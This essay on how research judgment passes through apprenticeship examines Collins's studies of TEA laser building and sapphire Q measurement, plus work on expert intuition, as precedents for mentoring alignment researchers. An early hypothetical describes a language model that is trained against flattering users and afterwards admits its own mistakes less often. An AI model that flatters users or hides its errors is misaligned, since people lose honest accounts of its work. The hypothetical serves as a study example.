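# Apprenticeship in laboratory science, surgery and chess as precedents for mentoring alignment researchers

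## What it means to pass on judgment, and when judgment can be learned

Alignment research aims to make AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, pursue what their developers and users intend. The field is young, and newcomers often train by working on a project under a more experienced researcher. Mentors often say that the hardest part of the job, knowing what to work on and what to believe, can be learned only this way. People have long said the same of laboratory physics, surgery and chess, which are older fields, so sociologists, surgeons and psychologists have had time to study how training in them works.

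Apprenticeship here means learning by doing real work alongside an experienced person, with growing responsibility. Research judgment means the ability to choose well which problem to take, which experiment to run and which result to believe when no rule gives the answer. Researchers, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, also call it research taste.

### What a mentor can pass on

Suppose a researcher three months into alignment work has successfully trained a small language model to stop flattering its users. While checking the results, she happens to notice that the model now also admits its own mistakes less often. The difference looks large, but it is based on only fifty test conversations. She can drop it and finish the project she promised, or spend a month finding out why it happens. The cause could be chance or a bug in the script that scores the conversations. The effect might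 also be real but uninteresting. Or training against one fault might tend to produce another, which would matter to a lot of people's work. There is no formula for deciding whether the question is worth a month of her time.

Her mentor could offer three kinds of help. He could show her how to rerun the test so that chance becomes an unlikely explanation. That is a technical skill, and a statistics course would teach most of it, though a surgeon's technical skill is partly manual. He could also tell her that this script miscounts apologies, which everyone in the group knows but nobody has written down. That is know-how about one apparatus, very useful in this group but nearly useless elsewhere. Only the third kind of help is research judgment. He could tell her that the effect, if real, would be worth more than her original project, and that she should spend a week on it before committing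 a month.

Evidence about one of these is easily mistaken for evidence about all of them. An essay on the blog Nintil describes the case of Fogbank, a material used in making atomic weapons. Decades after the last batch, a new team tried to produce it again. Even with the original instructions and access to people from the original project, they needed many years and millions of dollars. An impurity that nobody on the first team had known about turned out to be essential. The case is good evidence that know-how about a process can be lost, but it has no bearing on whether anyone on the first team was good at deciding which materials were worth making.

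Technical skill, know-how and judgment can all include tacit knowledge, which the sociologist Harry Collins (2001) described as knowledge or ability that people pass on by contact but have not put, or cannot put, into words, formulas or diagrams. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell" (*Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* traces the line to his book *The Tacit Dimension*). Polanyi thought that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master picks up the rules of the art, including rules the master does not know he is following. Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* collects his statements on this. Polanyi acknowledged that "to learn by example is to submit to authority" (quoted in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*), because the apprentice has to trust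 the master's way of working before seeing why it works.

Some of this knowledge may be impossible to put into words, and some may just never have been written down. LSE's *Tacit Knowledge* finds both a weak and a strong reading in Polanyi. On the weak one, people can follow rules without stating them, and on the strong one, nobody could state them. If the strong reading is right, apprenticeship is the only way to learn, but if the weak one is right, a patient interviewer might get a good part of the knowledge into words.

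At least one case favours the weak reading. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Researchers then asked them about particular incidents and identified a set of signs, some new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of those in adults. In a second study, researchers confirmed the signs with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a course for new staff. The course spread widely, though Kahneman and Klein give no figures for how well its students did afterwards.

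Polanyi's apprentice, who imitates a master uncritically, also copies the master's errors and can't tell them from good judgment. This is a worse problem than the master's inability to explain what he knows. It therefore makes sense to ask when anyone's judgment is worth passing on before asking whether it can be passed on.

### When experience makes judgment reliable

Kahneman and Klein came to that question with opposite experiences of expert judgment. Klein had studied firefighting commanders, who made good decisions, usually by thinking of a single plan, imagining whether it would work, and acting on it. Kahneman, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain. The two men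 expected to disagree about expert intuition but found that they mostly agreed.

Their shared account starts from Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. Recognition produces good judgments only if the environment is regular, with stable relationships between observable cues and what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those relationships, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". A burning building very probably gives signs before it collapses, but a stock price probably gives no public sign of where it will go, because traders would already have acted on it. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker counts as regular because good players find better bets, though they still lose plenty of hands.

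Confidence is a poor guide to good judgment, for both masters and apprentices. People feel sure when the information in front of them is consistent, even if it is unreliable, and a lucky guesser can feel as sure as an expert. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise looking at the environment and the person's history of learning in it, and giving little weight to how sure the person sounds.

Experience does not reliably correct researchers' judgment either. In a study begun in 1969, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experienced methodologists, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would use in various realistic experiments. They chose badly and ignored rules they certainly knew. Sample size can be calculated with a formula, so choosing it is not strictly a matter of research judgment. But the result still counts against relying on experience, which had failed to correct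 the error even where anyone could compute the right answer.

Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" when feedback is plentiful and accurate and connects outcomes to the decisions behind them, and "wicked" when feedback is poor, misleading or missing. His best-known example is a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues to make his diagnoses, without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions came true because he was infecting them. An apprentice would have learned the technique from him and seen it succeed every time.

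*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) calls a learning environment kind if the setting where a person learns matches the setting where they use what they learned, apart from random noise, and wicked if it doesn't. In one of its examples, a manager hires only applicants with high test scores and never finds out how the others would have done, so he lacks part of the evidence about the test. The researcher with the surprising result is in the same position, because if she drops it, she will probably never learn what the month would have turned up. The paper also lists the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid an option that went badly once and so never discover that it was usually fine. A researcher who wastes her first month on a bug may ignore odd results for years.

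Expert judgment is more common in some occupations than in others. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that competence depends partly on the person (knowledge, psychological traits, cognitive skills, decision strategies) and partly on whether the task has suitable characteristics, which earlier researchers had neglected. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary of his review, he found real expertise in chess masters, livestock judges, test pilots, mathematicians and physicists, and poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein think this unevenness is normal.

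Physicists and mathematicians are on the good list, but whether that shows researchers develop sound judgment depends on which tasks were tested. In the research on physicists that Larrick and Feiler (2015) describe in *Expertise in Decision Making*, experts looked past surface features, such as an inclined plane, to the principle that solves the problem. Those problems have known solutions. A physicist could be superb at solving them and ordinary at deciding which unsolved problem deserves the next three years. If expertise is as patchy as Kahneman and Klein believe, nobody should assume that skill in solving problems brings skill in choosing them.

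Larrick and Feiler contrast weather forecasters with clinical psychologists. When forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. In early studies, practising clinicians diagnosed no better than psychology students. Forecasters make predictions every day from reliable cues and learn within a day whether it rained, whereas clinicians may never learn for certain whether a patient had the condition.

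### Six conditions

This research and Polanyi's point about trust suggest six things to look for in a field before relying on apprenticeship to pass on good judgment.

1. An agreed test of success, meaning an outcome that practitioners accept as showing that the work was good. A laser fires, or a player wins the game. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain General Models of Expertise*, note that a single kind of task, choosing moves, may be enough to measure skill in chess, whereas musical skill has several parts and a musician may be strong in only some. Where no definitive test exists, one fallback, which *Context Matters in Expert Performance* credits to Weiss and Shanteau, is to ask whether a person treats like problems alike and unlike problems differently. That is a weak substitute. Larrick and Feiler point out that an astrologer can reason with perfect consistency and no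 connection to what happens.

2. A short feedback delay, which is the time between a decision and learning whether it was right. During a long delay other causes pile up, and it gets harder to say what the decision contributed.

3. Many repetitions. A common estimate for mastery is 10,000 hours, though Larrick and Feiler cite chess players who became grandmasters in about 3,000. For judgment, the number of separate decisions with a known result probably matters more than the hours. A researcher who commits a month at a time makes at most twelve such decisions a year.

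4. Proven masters: teachers whose skill the field's test of success has shown, and not only their reputation. Polanyi's apprentice needs this most, having agreed to trust the master in advance. Larrick and Feiler accept only superior performance that a person can reproduce as expertise, since credentials and luck can both look like skill. Even a proven master may teach badly, because a skill that has become automatic is hard to take apart for a beginner.

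5. A stable subject, so that what the learner picked up still holds when the time comes to use it. This is Hogarth's match between two settings, stretched over a career. A master's hard-won sense of what works can go out of date while the master's confidence stays where it was.

6. Real work that a learner can take part in. The case for this one comes from Polanyi and from the idea of apprenticeship itself, and the psychology of feedback gives it less support. Larrick and Feiler's model of an ideal learning environment is a video game, where failure is cheap and the next attempt starts at once, and pilots learn a good deal in simulators. But if experts cannot fully describe what they do, a learner who never joins the work will miss whatever the simulator's designers didn't know to include.

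The test of success matters more than the other conditions for learning judgment. Without it, learners get no clear feedback, fast or slow; repetition may only reinforce a habit; and nobody can tell masters who have proven their skill from those who are merely respected.

### How a precedent supports a conclusion

A practice carries over to a new field only if the conditions that made it work are also present there. The fact that surgeons learn by apprenticeship therefore does not by itself show that alignment researchers should. Anyone relying on a precedent has to show that the practice worked in its original field, work out which conditions it depended on, and check for those conditions in the new field.

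It is hard to show that a master has passed on judgment, because good masters tend to get good students. Hogarth and colleagues describe a firm that gives its new hires excellent mentors. The hires do well, and the manager credits the hiring test. A famous laboratory can make the opposite mistake, admitting the most able students and crediting the mentoring for their success. This is a selection effect, in which observers attribute to training a result that came from who was admitted.

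Training methods also differ in which conditions they require. A chess player can check old games against a computer without a master, but needs an answer key, meaning a known correct answer to score each decision against. A physicist learning to set up a difficult instrument needs someone who can make it work, but not thousands of repetitions. So a field that lacks one of the six conditions may still be able to borrow some of an older field's methods.

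Sometimes people can supply a missing condition. In earlier experiments, Hogarth and Soyer had participants watch simulated outcomes one after another, after which they gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. In medicine, each doctor's own experience is limited, so doctors also learn from pooled experience. Larrick and Feiler observe that students learn treatments from thousands of past studies before they begin to practise on patients. Neither remedy helps if there is no regularity to learn. The political scientist Philip Tetlock studied experts' long-range political forecasts, and Kahneman and Klein report that after fifteen years these highly educated specialists had done no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute the failure to the task, which they consider impossible, so more training would not have helped.

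## Copying the TEA laser from the laboratory that built it

Laser building has an unusually clear test of success, because anyone can see whether a laser works. In the early 1970s Harry Collins, then a sociology student, used this to study how scientists learn from one another. He followed the new TEA laser from the Canadian laboratory that invented it to the British laboratories that wanted their own. Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody he spoke to had managed to build one from written sources alone.

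### The device

In a carbon dioxide laser, an electric discharge adds energy to the gas, which releases some of it as a beam of infrared light. In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power by raising the gas pressure, but the discharge has to be even. At a few torr (normal air pressure is 760), electricity can spread through the gas fairly uniformly. Above that it tends to jump across in an arc, like lightning, and most of the gas gets no energy. At the start of 1970 nobody else had announced a laser that ran above about half an atmosphere.

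Then a Canadian defence research laboratory, which Collins calls "Origin", announced a laser that ran at full atmospheric pressure. Its electricity came in pulses too short for an arc to build up, and the discharge ran at right angles to the beam, which kept the voltage manageable. It was therefore called the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser. Origin had run the first one in early 1968 and a more sophisticated one that autumn, but both were military secrets for two years. In later "double discharge" lasers, a small preliminary discharge prepared the gas for the main pulse.

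The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and most of it was standard in any laser laboratory, so lack of money probably does not explain why some laboratories failed to copy the laser. Someone who had already built the simplest kind could build another in a few days. A double discharge laser might take several weeks, because some of the metal parts were hard to machine.

### Tracing who learned from whom

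By the summer of 1971, a year and a half after the announcement from Canada, TEA lasers were still not on sale, so a laboratory that wanted one had to build it. Collins found seven laboratories in Britain that had finished one or were still working on it, by asking each laboratory who else was doing it. He then checked for any he had missed. A questionnaire sent to every physics department in the country turned up three laboratories, research grant applications turned up four, and a search for papers citing the original articles turned up one, all of which he already had. He interviewed people and looked at the equipment at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

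Four of the British laboratories were trying to improve the laser itself, and three mainly wanted its beam for other experiments. Five were university departments. The most advanced was a government defence laboratory that Collins calls "Grimbledon".

He chose something so narrow because a working laser gave him a check that did not depend on anyone's memory. Other sociologists were mapping scientific communities with questionnaires and citation counts, which he thought could only pick up what scientists were aware of having learned. In *Harry's Code*, an interview with Jomisko (2013), he described the test for a working laser as pointing the beam at a lump of concrete to see if it smoked.

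Collins mapped the twelve main exchanges that laboratories had used in building their first TEA lasers. Four involved a long stay by a visiting fellow, a student on placement or a temporary worker. The others relied on visits and telephone calls. Nearly all followed older relationships. In six, the two laboratories were already exchanging information about other things, and in five there was some direct or indirect acquaintance. One began because a scientist had been best man at the wedding of someone in another department of the source laboratory. A Scottish university got its information from Americans, one of whom had taken a PhD in the same group under the same supervisor eight or ten years earlier. Only one exchange started with a plain letter, and it looked fragile until students began going there on placements.

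### What papers and visits could carry

A journal rejected Origin's first article because the referee did not find it particularly interesting. Most British scientists heard about the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* about a "Plywood Laser", so named because one version sat in a plywood box. A more detailed journal article appeared in June 1970, but it did not contain enough information to build the laser. By the time Collins wrote his paper, there was a considerable literature. Several groups had tried to build the laser from this literature, preprints and internal reports, but he knew of none that had succeeded.

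Other laboratories failed to build the laser from the early papers partly because the papers weren't written as instructions. They were written to establish who had done it first. A member of Origin, the laboratory that built the first TEA laser, told Harry Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. Because the writers were holding things back, these failures are weak evidence about what words can convey.

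A fairer test was just beginning, in which an American university group set out to build the laser from an unusually detailed article in the *Review of Scientific Instruments*. The article included scale drawings, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool. The group first phoned the article's authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. After the call, they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to have someone else machine them. Collins did not yet know whether their laser would work.

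Personal contact did not guarantee success either. Groups often visited a laboratory with a working laser, built their own, failed to make it work, and had to visit or phone again. Even experienced builders had trouble. One scientist said that laboratories do not normally demonstrate their big lasers because the lasers work perhaps one day in five. Another had four theories of how his device worked, all contradicting each other. One British group, which started too late for Collins to include it in his set, built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but couldn't make it work or see why, and gave up.

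Every laboratory that successfully taught another had a working TEA laser of its own. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed. He concluded that the knowledge could not be separated from the person who had the skill. Two second-hand stories in a footnote are weak evidence for so broad a conclusion, but they are plausible. Someone who has never built the laser hasn't had to find out what the instructions leave out, so he can't warn anyone about it. This is a reason to want a proven master even for something as concrete as building an instrument.

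### A transformer and a banister rail

Two of the paper's examples show that a learner could examine a working laser closely, with its owners' full cooperation, and still leave without what he needed to copy it.

A spokesman at Origin told Collins that the success of one laboratory's TEA laser depended on the inductance of its transformer. Inductance is the tendency of a circuit to resist sudden changes in current, so it affects how short and sharp an electrical pulse can be. At the time, people thought it quite insignificant in this part of the laser, and the spokesman noticed it only because of his previous experience. A less experienced visitor would have had no reason to ask about the transformer, and his hosts would have had no reason to mention it. He could have gone home, used a different transformer, and never found out why his laser failed.

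The other concerns the electrodes, which in one double discharge design had a special curved shape called the Rogowski profile. The source laboratory supplied the equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory had made the shapes roughly, with templates and a file, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that communication between the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, as much as an entire laser might cost.

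Something crucial about the transformer went unmentioned, while the source laboratory passed on a requirement for the electrodes that did not exist. Polanyi's trusting apprentice also risks learning false requirements. Here, other people made cruder electrodes and their lasers still fired, which showed that the requirement was unnecessary. Without such a clear test, electrodes made from a banister rail would probably have looked like shoddy work.

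Anyone could have put both pieces of information in a paper as short sentences, "Check the inductance of the transformer" and "A rough curve will do," once somebody knew they were true and worth saying. These examples therefore support the weak reading of Polanyi more than the strong one.

### What competing laboratories kept back

The six laboratories other than Grimbledon hardly cooperated, though the British one that could not machine its electrodes might have learned about the file from the one that used it. In eight of the fifteen possible pairings among the six, Collins found no sign that the laboratories had heard of each other's TEA lasers, although Grimbledon could have given any of them the full list. When his own interviews revealed the names, nobody made contact. Later he deliberately told one laboratory about useful progress at another, and that had no effect either.

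Collins's main explanation is competition. Nobody reported being refused a visit, and nearly everyone told him their laboratory was open to visitors. But some hosts kept secrets by showing only part of the equipment. Others answered every question but volunteered nothing, which works well because a visitor who doesn't understand the device won't think to ask about the important parts. One scientist said he had told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". People admitted to this tactic only when asked detailed technical questions, so an ordinary survey about openness would probably have missed it.

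Collins thinks Grimbledon was generous because it was too far ahead for any British university to threaten its reputation. But the people best able to teach were also in high demand. The number of enquiries became a burden for Grimbledon, and there is some evidence that the laboratory became harder to reach. The burden was heavier for one of the laser's inventors, who said that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and that conferences and lectures had stopped his development programme for a full year.

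Deliberate concealment complicates the case for tacit knowledge, since a scientist who withholds a detail could put it into words. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, explains that Collins came to treat secrets as tacit only in relation to particular circumstances and relationships, and as less interesting in theory than knowledge that may be impossible to state. The distinction hardly matters at first to a learner, who can't tell whether a paper's author hid the detail he needs, forgot it or never knew it. Working under someone who wants him to succeed removes the deliberate gaps but leaves the others.

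### Building a second one

Even someone who has built a laser can find the next one hard to build. Collins and a colleague, Harrison, returned to laser building in a 1975 paper, and Collins (1985) made the copying of the TEA laser one of three case studies in *Changing Order*. One scientist in the study already had a working laser and wanted to make another like it, with explicit instructions and his own experience to guide him. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, even this limited task was surprisingly difficult. Neither rivalry nor poor communication between laboratories can explain the difficulty. A person can apparently build a working device without knowing which of its features make it work. Difficulties like this are common in laboratory work, and *The Cycle of Doubt* (2025), on how scientists cope when they fail to produce data, cites Collins and Harrison among several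 studies of such failures.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained that the wire between the laser's top electrode and a large capacitor, which stores the charge for the pulse, had to be short because a long one had too much inductance. People who had seen a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor up close to the electrode. People who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers didn't work. The diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams don't show how far apart the parts should be.

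Collins has written that, in the early days, scientists who copied existing lasers built in short leads "without knowing why". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects to calling this tacit knowledge. If nobody knew that the length mattered, nobody had any knowledge about it to pass on, tacit or otherwise, and the short leads were just a by-product of copying.

An apprentice who copies a master picks up whatever the master does, whether it helps or not. A builder who copied a TEA laser faithfully got the short lead, which was essential, but could also have ended up with precisely machined electrodes, which were a waste of money. He couldn't tell which features mattered until someone worked out the physics. Copying everything is a sensible way to start when nobody understands why something works, but it remains expensive until someone starts leaving things out to see what happens.

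The second laser also makes the failures of people who worked from papers slightly weaker evidence that a visit was necessary. If a builder with experience and instructions could struggle, then failure was common for everyone, and some of the failures without a visit had other causes.

### Collins's later account

In the interview *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), Collins says he had never heard of the phrase "tacit knowledge" when he wrote up the British interviews as a master's dissertation in 1971. The sociologist Mike Mulkay, a referee for the journal, pointed out that this was Polanyi's idea, so Collins put the term into the paper and its title. His own idea came from the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Peter Winch. He thought that learning to build a laser was like learning a language, which people pick up by spending time among those who speak it and joining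 what Wittgenstein called a form of life. Polanyi, in his view, was more concerned with personal understanding and instinct. Collins says the borrowed label has been both good and bad for him.

A newcomer should look for a master if Polanyi is right, and for a community if Collins is. On Collins's view, a student who moved to a good laboratory might learn a great deal even if they rarely saw its head. The laser study can't show which view is right, because it traces links between laboratories, and a visitor to a laboratory encounters both the expert and the surroundings.

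In a 2010 book, summarised in Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds (his work on sapphire had used five). Somatic knowledge is bodily, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective knowledge comes from living in a society, like knowing how to behave in a particular city's traffic. Relational knowledge goes unsaid because of how people stand to one another. They want to keep it secret, explaining it would take too long, or they don't realise it is important. Commoncog uses the TEA laser to illustrate relational knowledge, which people could in principle write down with enough time and effort. Replying to reviewers of the book, Collins called relational knowledge the key to telling the three kinds apart.

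Building the laser, Collins's best-known example, required the kind of tacit knowledge that is easiest to make explicit. Even so, it took years and several failed lasers before anyone knew what to write down.

His account of the results has also become simpler over time. In the interview with Fetz he calls it "a very clean result" that everyone with a working laser had spent time with people who had one, and those whose lasers didn't work had not. In the 1974 paper, though, attempts often failed after visits, and telephone calls were among the contacts that helped. He told Physics Today that the journals held very good information on how to build the laser, whereas in 1974 some of the scientists had told him that the early articles would have been more misleading than helpful.

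In a passage Commoncog quotes from his 2010 book, Collins says that scientists who used only published papers failed to build the laser, even when the papers included machining instructions and manufacturers' part numbers. His 1974 paper describes only one attempt that used such a detailed article. That attempt was still under way, and the group had already talked to someone by phone, so it was not relying on the article alone. Collins may well have learned the outcome later, but the 1974 paper does not establish that even excellent instructions fail.

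### How much the study can support

Collins acknowledged in 1974 that he had chosen this case rather than sampling at random, and that it was probably unusually good for making his point. The field was new, so the scientists had picked up little of the relevant skill in their own training and had to learn it from each other, which he could observe. Much of the skill was also built into objects he could see. In an older field, newcomers would already have absorbed most of it during their apprenticeships, and he might have found very little passing between laboratories.

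He also did not claim that building the laser from papers was impossible. Someone could always reinvent it without reading anything. This was plausible, since Grimbledon and a French laboratory built a double discharge laser no more than six months after Origin, though the simpler first design seems not to have occurred to them.

It is also hard to conclude that contact is necessary, because a group that keeps failing and doesn't want to give up will sooner or later phone someone who has succeeded. Nearly every group that eventually succeeds will therefore have had contact, even if contact only saved it time. Access also depended on old friendships and previous exchanges, so the groups that got help may have been better connected and more experienced to begin with. The map leaves out visits that produced nothing, so it can't show how often a visit helps.

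The transformer and the electrodes are better evidence than the overall pattern, because in those cases we can see exactly what was missing and what difference it made. They are good evidence that the published record in a new experimental field leaves out important details, and that the people who wrote it often don't know which ones. The evidence that nobody can succeed without a visit is much weaker.

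Collins believed that his argument applied to theoretical work too. Earlier surveys had suggested that theorists were not aware of getting much from informal sources, and he replied that people can be unaware of an important source. That is true, but it only answers an objection and isn't evidence for his claim. He had no test for theorists comparable to seeing concrete smoke under a working laser, and he said that he did not know how to study the growth of theoretical ideas directly.

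All of this depended on being able to tell who had learned to build the laser. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, sees a tension in Collins's work between the realism behind his idea of tacit knowledge and the constructivism elsewhere, which emphasizes how scientists settle facts by agreement. The laser study is firmly realist, because builders could disagree about whose design was best but did not have to negotiate over whether there was a beam. Collins no longer had such a clear test when he applied the same method to gravitational wave detectors.

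These laboratories shared know-how about one apparatus, but the study has no evidence about whether they also passed on research judgment. By the time the British groups asked for help, they had already decided that they wanted a TEA laser, and most of them had learned from a short magazine note that one could work. The impressive judgment came from Origin's scientists, who kept working on the idea although people had assured them, in writing and in person, that the principle could not possibly work. Collins did not investigate how they came to back it, or whether the people who trained with them became better at making such bets. A student on a long placement may have picked up some of that judgment, but building a working laser would not have shown whether they had.

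## What visits between Moscow and Glasgow passed on about measuring sapphire

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes physicists in Glasgow learning a small piece of research judgment from physicists in Moscow. They were trying to measure how long a sapphire crystal rings, and a disappointing number could mean either a poor crystal or a poor measurement. Unlike a laser builder, who could see whether his laser worked, they had to decide which explanation to believe before anyone could tell them the answer.

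### How long a crystal rings

A struck bell goes quiet as its vibration turns into heat. The quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly this happens. To find it, physicists set an object vibrating, leave it alone and time the decay. The ring-down time is how long the vibration takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size. Bourhill, Ivanov and Tobar (2015), in *Precision Measurement of a low-loss Cylindrical Dumbbell-Shaped Sapphire Mechanical Oscillator*, use the standard formula:

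Q = π × frequency × ring-down time

So the ring-down time is Q divided by π times the frequency. The crystals in Collins's study vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that frequency a Q of 400 million (4×10^8) means a ring-down time of 400,000,000 ÷ (π × 40,000), or about 3,180 seconds, which is 53 minutes. A Q of 50 million means less than 7 minutes. (Collins writes that ring-down times can run to tens of years, which is far too long for these crystals. He also says that a good crystal needs about 20 minutes of watching, and that fits the formula: in 20 minutes a crystal with a Q of 400 million would lose about a third of its vibration.)

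The measurements of sapphire mattered to people building gravitational wave detectors, which bounce laser light between heavy mirrors. Heat keeps the surface of a mirror in slight random motion, and this noise can hide a signal. Granata, Amato and colleagues (2019) explain in *Progress in the measurement and reduction of thermal noise in optical coatings* that materials with more internal friction produce more noise. A high Q means little friction, so sapphire looked like the best mirror material anyone knew of, provided the measurements were right.

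### Twenty years without a repeat

For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had been reporting quality factors (Qs) in sapphire of up to 400 million at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match them, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million.

Western physicists had some reason to doubt the Russians. They knew little about how good particular Russian laboratories were, and one physicist told Collins that the experiments involved a lot of "black magic". They also couldn't tell whether Moscow had better technique or just better crystals. The early work had been for the gyroscopes of cruise missiles, and the Moscow group let people think that it might have special military sapphire. But the result broke no known law of physics, Braginsky was respected in the field, and the Caltech theorist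 Kip Thorne championed him.

Moscow's high readings were also more credible because mistakes nearly always make Q look too low. A vibrating crystal can lose energy in many ways that the experimenter doesn't notice, but hardly anything will accidentally push it at its own 40,000 vibrations a second and keep it going. Short of fraud or faulty instruments, a high reading was therefore good evidence that the crystal was good, while a low reading was only weak evidence that it was bad.

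In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Nobody measured a high Q on either visit. Checkhov left a piece of Russian sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending it, but never got a Q above about 20 million. When they finally emailed Checkhov, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal wasn't as good as he had told them.

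He came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal. In mid-June, after the group had spent 90 hours in the laboratory in a week, they measured a Q above 100 million. American-grown sapphire gave a similar result, so Moscow's success had not depended on special Russian crystals. One of the Glasgow physicists then repeated the measurement at Stanford on an American crystal, with no Russian present.

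The Stanford measurement is the best evidence that a skill had passed from Moscow to Glasgow. The earlier failures and later success in Glasgow are weaker evidence than they look, because the crystal changed as well as the technique. A bad piece of sapphire caused some of the problems that had looked like a lack of skill that winter.

### Five kinds of knowledge

The crystal, a cylinder between 5 and 10 centimetres long, hangs in a single loop of thread or wire inside a vacuum chamber. A clamp above it grips the two ends of the loop. An electric field sets the crystal ringing, and a laser tracks the movement of one end face. Nearly all the difficulty is in stopping energy from leaking into the thread, the clamp and the remaining air. Collins identified five kinds of knowledge that people can learn from each other through contact.

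The first is concealed knowledge, which people keep back or journals have no room for. The Glasgow group pumped air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov pumped for about half as long, which let him do more runs. He accepted a vacuum ten or a hundred times worse because most trial runs didn't need a better one. Few papers would mention the vacuum in a trial run.

Collins thinks the vacuum may equally be a case of mismatched salience, where the teacher doesn't realise that the learner needs to be told something and the learner doesn't know what to ask. The length of the thread is a clearer example. Glasgow used threads about as long as those planned for real detectors, while Checkhov made his as short as he could. A thread has resonant frequencies and drains energy from the crystal if one of them is close to the crystal's. In a short thread these frequencies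 are further apart, so a match is less likely. The Moscow group's 1985 book contained a drawing of a very short suspension, but a reader could easily take it for a schematic, as laser builders had done with their circuit diagram.

Ostensive knowledge is what a person has to point at or demonstrate. Anyone can write down that the clamp must grip the thread sharply where it enters, without cutting it. But there are no units for how much care to take, and the Glasgow group learned this by seeing how many tiny adjustments Checkhov thought worth making. The right amount of grease on the thread was similarly hard to specify. Too much makes the crystal wobble, and too little makes the thread stick and slip. After one run gave a slightly low Q, a Glasgow physicist told Collins that the band of grease on the crystal hadn't looked quite thick enough. He may well have been right, but he already knew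 the result, and asking him before the run would have been a fairer test.

Unrecognised knowledge passes from one person to another without either noticing that it matters. Collins puts the choice of thread and the greasing partly in this category. Checkhov sometimes greased a fine Chinese silk thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied the ear method and found that some people's skin worked reliably, some people's worked only occasionally, and some people's was too dry. Their notebook records a switch "from George-grease back to Fred-grease".

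Uncognizable knowledge, the last kind, covers things people do without knowing how, and perhaps without being able to find out, such as forming sentences in their own language. Collins thinks none of it passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the broad language of physics. If he is right, the sapphire case doesn't support the strong reading of Polanyi, that nobody could ever put tacit knowledge into words.

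### Learning not to believe a low number

The leader of the Glasgow group, whom Collins calls Donald, said that they had learned patience most of all. Previously, if several runs in a morning gave the same Q, they would have been tempted to accept it as the crystal's Q. Checkhov would spend days changing one thing after another by tiny amounts before he believed such a number.

He was right to, because if mistakes only ever lower the reading, the highest reading is the closest to the truth. Ten identical low readings may show only that the same leak was there each time. Bourhill and colleagues reason similarly about their own sapphire, treating each Q they measured as a lower limit for that length of wire.

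Such patience would be a bad habit in the many experiments where errors can push a result either way. A researcher who keeps adjusting the apparatus until the hoped-for number appears will probably get it eventually, whether or not it is true. The patience that the Glasgow researchers learned was good judgment about one measurement, but a student who took it as a general lesson about persistence could be badly misled in these other experiments.

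Still, it comes closer to research judgment than anything in the laser study. Checkhov had no formula for when to stop, and he had to weigh another day's work against the chance that the crystal really was poor. Nobody checked whether the Glasgow physicists became better at such decisions in other experiments.

The visits also didn't settle whether sapphire was worth all this effort, which was a bigger judgment than when to believe a reading. Moscow physicists later found that other properties made sapphire less suitable for mirrors, a finding people in the field called "the Braginsky bombshell". Detectors that run at room temperature don't use it for their mirrors because it expands too much with heat, which creates its own losses, according to *Technology for the next gravitational wave detectors* (2016). KAGRA, a Japanese detector with cooled mirrors, does use it.

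### Trusting the Russians first

After only a few days in Russia, the Glasgow physicists became sure that the Moscow results were genuine, although they had seen no high readings there. They stayed sure through months of failure and the email about the wrong crystal. Collins points out that in research on the paranormal, people would treat such a sequence almost as disproof.

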